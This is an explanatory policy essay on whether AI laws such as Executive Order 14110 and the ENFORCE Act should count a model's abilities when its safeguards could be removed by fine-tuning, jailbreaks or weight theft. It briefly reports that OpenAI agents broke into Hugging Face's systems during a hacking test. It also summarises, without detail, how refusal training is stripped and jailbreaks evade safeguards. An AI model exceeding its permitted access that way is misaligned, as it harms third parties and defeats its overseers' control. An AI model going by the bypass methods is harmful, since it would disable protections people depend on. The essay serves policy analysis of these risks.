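# Whether an AI model's capabilities count for regulation when its safeguards could be removed or the model modified

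## The legal clauses and the question they raise

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have to define the models they apply to. Some define them by the amount of computing power used in training, and others by what the model can do, particularly whether it can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Defining models by ability is difficult because developers usually add safeguards to capable models, meaning anything intended to stop users from accessing a dangerous ability. A model may be able to explain how to culture a pathogen but refuse whenever someone asks. If a user could remove that safeguard in an afternoon, or train the model a little further and give it an ability it lacked, a regulator has to decide whether to treat the model as already dangerous.

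Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and the ENFORCE Act, a US bill of May 2024, both covered AI models that somebody could modify into dangerous ones, even if the models had safeguards. The two texts used nearly the same wording, and neither is in force today. People who work on AI policy still disagree about this position. Some would count a model's abilities whatever its safeguards. Others would count only the abilities users can actually reach, and only to the extent that these exceed what existing tools offer. A middle view is that it depends on how hard the modification is.

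### Models, weights and safeguards

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine the model's output for any given input. The developer trains the model by adjusting the weights over enormous amounts of data until the outputs improve. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also applies the term to weights saved partway through training and to those of later, altered versions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on.

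An open-weight model is one whose developer has released the weights to the public, normally as a download, and cannot recall the copies. A hosted model stays on machines that the developer controls, and everyone else uses it through an app or a programming interface. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill against the copying of American models, similarly defines "closed-source" models as those whose owner keeps the weights, sets the terms of use, and gives outsiders no means of obtaining, altering or hosting the model without permission. Outsiders can still modify some hosted models, because some developers have sold customers the chance to train them further, and thieves may also steal the weights.

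Refusal training is the most common safeguard. After its main training run, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for nerve agent if its training data contained one. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of declining harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and the knowledge needed to answer those requests can remain there too. That knowledge is the model's latent capability, meaning what it can do once its safeguards are removed.

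A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks a model's requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developer of a hosted model can run classifiers on every conversation, but a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave them out.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than the original training used. Businesses fine-tune models to handle insurance claims or write in a house style. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing requests, or teach it a subject it did not know. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a prompt to get a harmful answer past the safeguards without changing the model's weights. The prompt might use role-play, disguise the question, or lead up to it with a long series of innocent ones. Jailbreaks can work on both hosted and open-weight models.

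### Executive Order 14110

The part of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relevant to removable safeguards is its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is a term from export law for goods with both civilian and military applications. To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data without human labels. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), be useful in a wide range of contexts, and be a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety.

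The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; conducting powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and escaping human control or oversight by deception or concealment. Under a closing sentence, models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the dangerous uses.

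President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, the order's definition had already served as a template for the ENFORCE Act.

### The ENFORCE Act

On 8 May 2024, Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 8315, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act. Its purpose was narrower than the order's, but its legal force was potentially much greater. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive technology, could already block sales of advanced chips. According to the committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), BIS had no clear authority over AI systems themselves, so a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. The bill would have given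 BIS that authority, and power over Americans who work with foreign AI laboratories, without requiring it to use either.

The act's scope depended on the term "covered artificial intelligence system". AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a copy of the text held in an archive of AI legislation, gives an interim definition that was to last until the Secretary of Commerce issued regulations with a permanent one. The Secretary had 365 days to issue them and wide freedom over their content. The interim definition has four parts: three tests and an instruction about how to apply them.

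Under the word "exhibits", the bill covered a system that already shows high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to American national security and foreign policy. It set no score for "high". It listed the order's three dangers, with changes of detail, but only as examples, introduced by "such as by". A tester who puts dangerous questions to a model that refuses them will mostly measure its refusals, so developers who want to know the latent capability test a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained or altered not to refuse.

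The bill's wording was "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit", with "foreseeably" replacing the order's "easily". "Easily" concerns how much money, time, skill and data a modification takes, while "foreseeably" concerns whether a sensible person could have predicted it. A modification can meet either test without meeting the other. If a hostile government spent tens of millions of dollars training a downloaded model in weapons chemistry, that would be foreseeable but not at all easy. The reverse would be true of a trick that takes ten minutes on a laptop but that nobody had thought of. Foreseeable but difficult modifications are surely more common than easy but unforeseeable ones, so the bill's word is on the whole the broader one.

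Neither text defined its adverb or specified who would do the modifying and with what budget. The most serious gap for anyone trying to apply them is that neither settled what counts as modification. The phrase "modified to exhibit" can be read to include both removing a safeguard so that an existing ability becomes usable (unlocking) and training or equipping a model to do what it could not do before (adding capability).

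*Even with technical safeguards.* The bill moved the order's closing sentence into the body of the definition. A system counts whether or not its developer supplies measures that "attempt to prevent" users from exploiting the dangerous ability. The more natural reading is that "attempt" covers every safeguard, including effective ones, and that Congress would have disregarded them all. On that reading, a well-guarded hosted model meets the definition without being modified. A developer's lawyer might instead argue that a safeguard that demonstrably succeeds is more than an attempt.

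The limb "can reasonably be expected to exhibit" has no counterpart in the order. It covers a system in which nobody has yet found the dangerous ability, if there is good reason to expect it. The bill's example is a system technically similar to, or performing as well as, models "in which relevant capabilities have emerged unexpectedly". The drafters evidently had in mind that developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after finishing it. The limb does not repeat the phrase about safeguards, but it refers back to the same capabilities, so it would be odd to disregard safeguards for tested models but not for untested ones.

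Set side by side, the two definitions differ in several other respects, nearly all of them in the direction of greater breadth.

| | Executive Order 14110 | ENFORCE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | General-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters | AI systems of any size or purpose, including their weights |
| Modification | "could be easily modified" | "could foreseeably be modified" |
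| Safeguards | Make no difference | Make no difference |
| Help with weapons | To non-experts | To "experts or non-experts" |
| Cyberattack | "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "offensive cyber operations" |
| Abilities nobody has yet observed | No provision | Count if one can reasonably expect them |
| Main consequence | Reports to the government | Possible licence requirement for exports and related work |

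The order's size condition kept out small and specialised models, however dangerous they might become. The bill had no equivalent condition. It also mentioned experts, so a model that merely saves a trained virologist some months of work could fall within the bill but outside the order.

In his remarks to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as the committee published them, McCaul described more modest controls that would cover "closed AI systems" and leave open-source models unaffected. The text as introduced contained no such exemption. If anything, its language about modification fits open-weight models best, since those are the ones outsiders can modify.

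The bill had support from both parties. The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8315* (2024), names Republican John Moolenaar and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild as McCaul's original co-sponsors. LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists twelve sponsors in all, eight Republicans and four Democrats. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, reported that the committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, two weeks after its introduction.

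The software trade association SIIA objected that a licensing regime was poorly suited to fast-changing AI models and would give foreign competitors an advantage. It recommended building on the process under Executive Order 14110. That order, like the proposed regime, disregarded safeguards and counted abilities a model could gain through modification, so the association must have been objecting chiefly to the licence.

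McCaul also tried to attach the ENFORCE text to the defence bill for fiscal year 2025, an annual bill that Congress reliably passes in some form. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the floor, and MeriTalk reported that it cut more than 1,300 proposals to 350. The ENFORCE text did not become law that way, and H.R. 8315 lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

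Later federal proposals handle the definition differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) uses the ENFORCE Act's term, "covered artificial intelligence system", but does not define it. A new centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have 180 days to publish a definition, but no power to regulate anyone under it. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) defines a foundation model by its broad training data and adaptability, without any test of danger. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would let the Secretary of Defense designate frontier models on several grounds, including "potential for misuse". That wording would allow the Secretary to consider latent capability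 but would not require it.

Legal definitions have more often relied on computing power than on ability. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets the same threshold and counts any fine-tuning by the model's own developer toward the total. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 returned to ability and identifies "covered frontier models" by classified benchmarks, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Because the benchmarks are secret, people outside the government cannot tell whether they measure a model with its safeguards on or off.

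### Coverage and obligation

A law can ignore safeguards when defining which models it covers and still give them great weight in the obligations it places on the people responsible for those models. A definition that disregards safeguards therefore need not be as harsh as it sounds. Rules on industrial hazards often work this way. For example, the amount of chlorine at a plant determines whether it is inspected, and inspectors then pass or fail it on the condition of its tanks.

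The Biden administration's 2023 order defined dual-use foundation models without regard to their safeguards. It required companies developing such models to report the results of red-team tests (organised attempts to make a model misbehave) and the mitigations they had adopted. The government would thus learn how good the safeguards were from developers who might otherwise have cited those safeguards as a reason not to report. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duty also depended on the amount of computation used in training. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A developer could check its training records to see whether it had to report, without arguing about what was easy to modify.

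The 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives separates coverage from obligations more completely. Coverage depends on how much computing went into a model, which safeguards don't change. Safeguards matter for the obligations, because licensed private auditors would judge whether a developer's mitigations are adequate. The draft defines adequate mitigations as those good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It also counts releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of that risk.

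There is a sound reason for the separation. If a good safeguard took a model out of a law's coverage, the developer would in effect decide whether the law applied to it, and the regulator might never see the evidence. But this argument weakens as the obligation gets heavier. A developer that has to report a model that turns out to be well guarded has only done some extra paperwork. A developer that needs a licence before any foreigner may use its model could lose most of its market as soon as the requirement applies, however good the safeguards later prove. Licensing officials under the ENFORCE Act could perhaps have treated strong safeguards as grounds for approval, but the bill as introduced contained no instruction to do so.

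### Four imaginary models

Four hypothetical models make the disagreement easier to follow. The danger at issue is serious help with a biological weapon.

Model A is a hosted model with strong safeguards, including refusal training, classifiers that run on every conversation, and customer identity checks. A helpful-only version would be dangerous, but the version on sale is not, barring a successful jailbreak. Only the developer has the weights, so the language about modification matters little to A unless the developer sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. A is a test case for the words about technical safeguards. The definition covers A outright if it includes those words, but otherwise the answer depends on how well the safeguards hold.

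Model B has the same abilities as A, but it is open-weight, and refusal training is its only protection. It is a test case for the phrase "could be easily modified". If the refusals are easy to remove, B meets the wording of both the order and the bill. The words about safeguards then add hardly anything, because removing the safeguard is the modification.

Model C is also open-weight and about as capable as B in general, but its developer filtered the dangerous material out of the training data. Someone would have to teach C the missing biology, not just remove a refusal, so C tests whether "modified" includes adding a capability as well as unlocking one. The wording about safeguards is also hard to apply to C because, unlike A's classifiers, its filter can't be removed from the existing model. C without the filter would be a different model, which nobody has trained. Under the bill's last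 limb, an official might reasonably expect C to have B's abilities because the two are similar in design and overall performance, and C's developer would have to show that the filtering had worked.

Model D is a weaker open-weight model that would need long and expensive further training on specialised data before it became dangerous. Nobody could do this easily, but it is arguable whether somebody could do it foreseeably, so D tests the one-word difference between the order and the bill. It also shows why the word "modified" needs a limit. With enough data and computing power, a determined organisation can turn almost any open-weight model into something its developer never made, and past a certain point that organisation is building a new model, even if it started from D.

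## The case for counting capability whatever the safeguards

Model A is the hardest of the four imaginary cases for anyone who would count a model's capabilities whatever its safeguards. Nobody can get help with a pathogen from the version on sale without a jailbreak. The law would still treat A as if it had no safeguards, so people who favour this approach need a reason that holds even if those safeguards are good.

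Supporters of this view argue that a model's abilities outlast its safeguards. A model that learns virology in training keeps that knowledge in its weights for as long as a copy of them exists, but the developer can change the safeguards at any time. It might loosen a classifier because customers complain about false alarms, or offer some customers a less restricted service. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement about the hosted model GPT-6 Astra, describes a plan to give a small group of testers its advanced cybersecurity abilities at launch and other defenders the same abilities later, while everyone else would use the model under tighter limits. A regulator who tested only the general release would see the model in its least dangerous form.

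Weights are also easy to copy. Someone who steals Model A's weights does not get the classifiers, identity checks and monitoring, which run on the developer's machines. The refusal training comes with the weights, but the thief can try to train it away in private as many times as necessary. The same is true of anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can correct it for all users at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) points out that a developer cannot withdraw a model to fix it once the weights are released, and that the uncorrected copies remain available indefinitely. A safeguard on released weights therefore has to withstand every method of attack that anyone invents later.

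If this argument is right, the law has to apply while the safeguard still works, because by the time it fails, people whom no regulator can find may have the weights. Export control is the clearest case, because an official can refuse a licence only before the goods leave. Covering a harmless model by mistake is also easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. A regulator can take the harmless model off the list the next year, at some cost to the developer, but cannot recall the dangerous model's weights once they are public.

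The argument is strongest for open-weight models. For a hosted model, it depends on the chance that someone steals the weights or the developer later publishes them. A critic could fairly answer that the remedy for theft is better security. Supporters of the argument can agree, because security is one of the duties they want the law to impose, and the law can impose it only on models it covers.

### Refusals as a way out of the law

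Suppose a law covered only models that gave dangerous answers as supplied by their developers. A developer could take its model outside the law by training it to refuse the questions a regulator was likely to ask. The model would still contain the same knowledge, but the developer would no longer have any duty under that law to protect the weights or keep the refusals in place. This could happen without bad faith, since refusal training is already standard practice.

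OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, shows how much refusals can lower a score. One of its tests, which OpenAI wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, against a threshold of 80% taken from the consensus answers of experts. When OpenAI counted all refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%.

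The higher figure is an upper bound, because Astra would presumably have got some of those 16 questions wrong. If it had done as well on them as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%. That estimate is rough, since the 16 may have been harder, but a regulator relying on the raw score would probably have misclassified Astra.

OpenAI ran four tests at this level, which concerns help to novices in making known biological threats.

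| Test | Score with refusals counted as failures | Score with refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Practical know-how for biological threats | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The way OpenAI counted refusals changed the result on only one of the four tests. On the other three, Astra was above the threshold twice and below it once under either method. The distortion can be large, but it will not always change the result, and a regulator cannot know in advance when it will.

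Counting refusals as successes is a crude correction, so OpenAI also used a helpful-only version of Astra when testing for its most serious level of biological danger. One task was to predict how single mutations change the function of a human protein. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. Another was to predict how well bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of different mammals. The two versions scored 0.45 and 0.42 respectively, against a threshold of 0.75. Removing the refusals made little difference, which is good evidence that Astra lacked the ability. A low score from the ordinary version alone might have reflected refusals instead.

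The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's internal rules on dangerous capabilities, sets out the company's general method for testing models. Testers use a version that hardly ever refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, and treat the result as a lower bound on what an attacker might achieve. Anthropic has also tested versions of its Claude models with the safety training removed.

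The Future of Life Institute applied the same reasoning to early research suggesting that chatbots were about as useful as a search engine to someone seeking dangerous information. The institute objected that the researchers had used hosted models with their safeguards in place, so the results did not show what a person with the weights could do.

Developers' practice supports the legal wording about safeguards better than the wording about modification. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tells testers to allow for the access outsiders will have. They should fine-tune a model if the company intends to release its weights, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Releasing an existing model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it, can also require a new assessment. Neither the Biden order nor the ENFORCE Act explicitly adjusts for such access. A developer could consistently accept that refusals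 should not count in a model's favour and still object to a law that treats a hosted model as if anyone could retrain it.

### Thresholds in developers' safety rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the framework, called for rating each model low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of danger: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's capacity to act on its own. Each model would be rated once without mitigations and once with them. The rating without mitigations covered the most dangerous versions of the model that OpenAI knew how to produce, including versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse.

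OpenAI used the two ratings for different decisions. If a model rated high or critical before mitigation, the company had to strengthen its security against theft of the weights. It could release a model only if it rated medium or below after mitigation, and continue developing it only if it rated high or below.

One example scenario in OpenAI's framework described a model that rated high for persuasion before mitigations and medium after them. OpenAI could release the model but still had to guard its weights. The stated purpose of the extra security was to stop anyone from getting around the mitigations by stealing the model. OpenAI had thus put the argument from theft into its own rules less than two months after the Biden order.

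OpenAI replaced this scheme in April 2025. The new framework dropped the low and medium ratings, which had no practical effect on decisions, and stopped giving models a second score after mitigation. Staff now compile a Capabilities Report to determine whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the remaining risk. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews both reports and advises the company's leadership, which decides. High capability requires adequate safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well.

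Developers commonly consider a model's capabilities before its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared components. These are points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts from the capability levels at which a model would be dangerous without additional mitigations. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes risk reports and their external review central.

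In August 2026 OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the company's rules. A model at that threshold can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, while smaller-scale work continued.

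On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical designation and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later. The evidence for the safeguards included jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The better refusals helped Astra qualify for release but did not remove the designation.

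Developers' rules are weaker evidence for a law than they may appear, because a company that classes its own model as dangerous still decides what happens next and can rewrite the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was doing so as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. Still, the rules show that the people who know these models best, and who have a commercial interest in a low estimate of danger, do not treat a model's refusals as evidence that it lacks an ability.

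### The view's supporters

The definitions in the Biden order and the ENFORCE Act reflect this view. The Act's sponsors endorsed it by signing on to the bill, but they argued for the bill on other grounds. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control* includes statements from McCaul, Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Wild, none of which mentions safeguards. McCaul spoke of closing a loophole that left AI software less controlled than hardware, and Krishnamoorthi spoke of Chinese access to systems that could assist a cyberattack on the United States. The committee also said the bill would give BIS no authority over existing systems, although the text as introduced contains no such exception.

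Other supporters were also thinking mainly of China. A coalition letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, urged Congress to pass the bill to keep American technology from the Chinese military. That aim supports disregarding safeguards, since a foreign army with a copy of a model's weights would have the means and the motive to remove them. Some of the people who signed the letter, however, may not have considered whether safeguards should count.

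In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, wrote that releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards trivial to remove and makes the model easier to fine-tune towards more dangerous abilities. It recommended that auditors of advanced open-weight models "must assume" that users could remove or bypass the built-in protections. Auditors should also assume that users could fine-tune the model, or combine it with other resources, to give it entirely new abilities. The institute thus expressly counted both the abilities that safeguards block and those that users could add, whereas the two legal definitions used the general word "modified" for any change that would make a model dangerous.

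The institute supported the ENFORCE Act but asked for amendments. It wanted the bill to establish that publishing an open-weight model counts as an export if the model meets specified conditions. Export law has traditionally left published material largely alone, so without that provision, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in China might have avoided the requirement by posting them online. The copy of the bill held by AGORA extended the licensing power to items outside existing controls, which may have been enough to cover published weights, but it did not expressly make posting them online an export, as the amendment would have done.

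### The incentive to build safeguards

The main objection is that a law which disregards safeguards gives developers no reason to build them. Safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its internal training and evaluation work took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work itself. It also warned that Astra's protections would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. If guarded and unguarded models have the same legal status, a developer might reasonably leave out safeguards to save money.

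The reply is that safeguards still count towards compliance, and their quality can determine whether a developer may release a covered model. OpenAI took this approach to Astra under its own rules. The Future of Life Institute proposed a similar approach for open-weight models, in which authorities could suspend a release if the safeguards were inadequate. It also wanted developers to be legally responsible for taking all reasonable measures to prevent retraining for illegal purposes. This approach may well give developers a stronger incentive to improve safeguards than a test of the released model's behaviour, because under such a test they gain no further legal benefit once the model refuses enough requests to pass.

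The reply fails when the law bans every model it covers. It also fails in practice when covered models need a licence and there is a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse applications unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve. In either case, the developer gets the same answer with excellent safeguards as with none. It may still build safeguards to satisfy customers or avoid lawsuits, but the law gives it no further incentive to do so.

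The ENFORCE Act did not go that far, because it left any licence requirement to the discretion of BIS, as the law firm Snell & Wilmer noted. Whether safeguards would have helped a developer therefore depended on rules that nobody had written. If BIS had granted licences for well-protected hosted models, developers would still have had an incentive to add safeguards. A presumption of denial for particular countries would have removed that incentive only for sales to those countries.

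A developer facing a ban still has a strong reason to improve its safeguards if doing so would end the ban. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model only until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Under an unconditional ban, the developer can escape only by making the model less capable, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as the developer of Model C did. Even that may not be enough if the law also counts abilities that someone could add later.

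The Future of Life Institute's proposals illustrate a further difficulty with open-weight models. If auditors must assume that users can remove any built-in protection, no such protection can persuade them that a dangerous open-weight model is safe to release. The developer of Model B could satisfy them only by showing that its safeguard survives modification. If nobody can build such a safeguard, the condition looks like an incentive but is in practice a ban on releasing the weights.

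## The case for counting only what users can reach and only what is new

A rule that in practice bans the release of Model B needs a benefit to justify the ban, and opponents of counting latent capability doubt that benefit for two reasons. First, they argue that harm comes from use, so the law should look at what users can get from a system as its developer supplies it. Second, they point to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If an ability is available elsewhere, they argue, another source of it adds little risk, however easily someone can unlock it.

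People often make these arguments together, but they can give opposite answers. A law based on use would not cover Model A as long as its safeguards hold, even if nobody has built anything as dangerous before. Model B may fall outside a law based on marginal risk even with no working safeguards, if equally capable weights are already online.

### Harm and use

Knowledge in a model's weights harms nobody until someone extracts it. If Model A's safeguards work, a regulator who treats the model as dangerous is judging it by a version that no customer can use.

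Ignoring safeguards also makes the category very wide. Much of the biology that helps someone design a vaccine would also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and repairing a software flaw and attacking it both start with finding it. A good general model without its refusals will therefore tend to be good at dangerous tasks too. As models improve, a definition based on latent capability will cover every leading model and then a growing number of ordinary ones, until it no longer helps a regulator decide which to examine first.

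SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) warns against stretching Executive Order 14110's definition of dual-use models on the basis of "theoretical capabilities". SIIA argued that if every large model counted as dual-use, all of them would face the order's reporting duties and perhaps export controls, with no measurable gain in safety. It proposed keeping the existing wording but reading the sentence about technical safeguards together with the phrase "could be easily modified", so that a model would fall outside the definition if its safeguards made dangerous modification extremely difficult.

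That reading would reward developers for durable safeguards, but it would make the sentence about safeguards almost redundant. A model with weak safeguards already meets the definition because someone could easily modify it. If strong safeguards exempt a model, the sentence seems to add few models, if any.

Other critics objected to the dual-use category itself. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, criticised a "problematic dual-use classification" in draft federal guidance on misuse. The Abundance Institute argued in *NTIA Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that whether a general-purpose tool is open or closed is not the main source of risk and should not change anyone's legal obligations. The phrase "easily modified" tends to make obligations depend on that difference, because it mainly affects open-weight models.

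The complaint that the category is too broad was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Critics could then call the dangerous abilities theoretical, but OpenAI has since classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattack under its own rules. If most leading models are dangerous without their safeguards, a category that includes them all is accurate, but it doesn't help rank them. A regulator could still separate the more dangerous models by raising the level of performance that counts as dangerous, without taking safeguards into account.

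For open-weight models, the argument from use has a more basic problem because the supplied safeguard is optional. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) are broadly sympathetic to open release but accept that users can fine-tune away the developer's safety training. Model B's behavior as supplied is therefore weak evidence of what its users can get from it.

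Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept the argument only for hosted models. They would assess a hosted model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, and an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could extract through fine-tuning. Their view carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, developed the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. They explain that it is not enough to ask what an ordinary user could do, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered copy for people who couldn't have removed them themselves. The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps some of those people out, but anyone who can run the altered copy has a model without the original refusals.

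Supporters of the argument can accept all this if they count altered copies as something users can reach. The argument then still protects Model A, but Model B's developer has to rely on marginal risk.

### The marginal-risk framework

The paper by Kapoor and colleagues is the leading academic statement of marginal risk, which they measure against both closed models and older technology. It sets out six steps for assessing a particular misuse and applies them to two cases as they stood in February 2024.

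| Step | Automated discovery of software flaws | Sexualised images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Individual hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
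| 3. Existing defences | Defenders scan their own software and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known malicious use of open models for this purpose | Vast numbers of images; fine-tuned models can depict a chosen person and need little skill |
| 5. Ease of defending against the added risk | AI helps defenders, who know their own systems best | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
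| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | Released models stay in use even if later ones have good safeguards |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

Applying the framework showed considerable added risk from open models in the case of sexualised images, so it does not simply excuse them. It is mainly useful for finding missing steps in an argument. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They considered those six insufficient to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

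On biological weapons, they observed that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information was on the internet. They cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over internet access, and suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack. But as the Future of Life Institute objected, early studies of this kind tested hosted models with safeguards on, so they are weak evidence about Model B.

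The low rating for software flaws is also dated. By April 2026 Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because it was so good at finding them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The six steps are still usable, but someone has to repeat them for each generation of models. A law that included the 2024 answer would now be out of date.

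Comparing a model with closed models also requires deciding whether the baseline is what a closed model's weights contain or what its customers can get. Suppose Model B matches the abilities of Model A, which is closed. B adds nothing under the first baseline, but under the second it adds everything that A's safeguards hold back. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told NTIA that the baseline should include the "capabilities" of closed models, which does not distinguish between the two. Kapoor and colleagues are more careful, and would have assessors examine how well a hosted model's defences work before comparing it with an open one. The same safety report found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, so the right baseline probably lies somewhere between the two. A regulator who uses marginal risk must still judge how well safeguards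 work.

### The NTIA report

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks, benefits and proper regulation of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted that the order focused particularly on what happens when users fine-tune such models or remove their safeguards. NTIA carried out the work, requesting comments in February 2024 and publishing its report that July.

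NTIA adopted marginal risk as its method and made the test demanding. A risk counted only if it met three conditions together:

1. It is greater for dual-use models with open weights than for those without.
2. It is greater for dual-use models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

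Model B would fail the second condition if it explained how to culture a pathogen no better than a search engine does, and the third if it did so no better than a model whose weights were published the year before. NTIA cautioned, however, that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It used the method to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit.

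Commenters from industry and civil society mostly agreed with the method, and several used it to argue against restrictions. GitHub said the evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. The data company Databricks wanted open weights to be allowed "even at the frontier level". The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted regulators to consider smaller models as well, because they could pose similar risks and would be much harder to contain.

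NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open weights and building the ability to respond, rather than restricting or promoting them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to conclude that they would never be justified. Officials were to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed, possibly by banning the release of certain weights. NTIA also wanted them to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. A shorter runway leaves the government less time to decide before the weights are released.

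The recommendation concerns what the government should do about open models, and it does not require the law to define covered models narrowly. Monitoring works better with wide coverage. NTIA even supported compulsory audits of some closed models, where the law allowed them, to indicate what open models would soon be able to do. It criticised the order's definition mainly for relying on size. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to qualify, but on several benchmarks it outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B, which did qualify.

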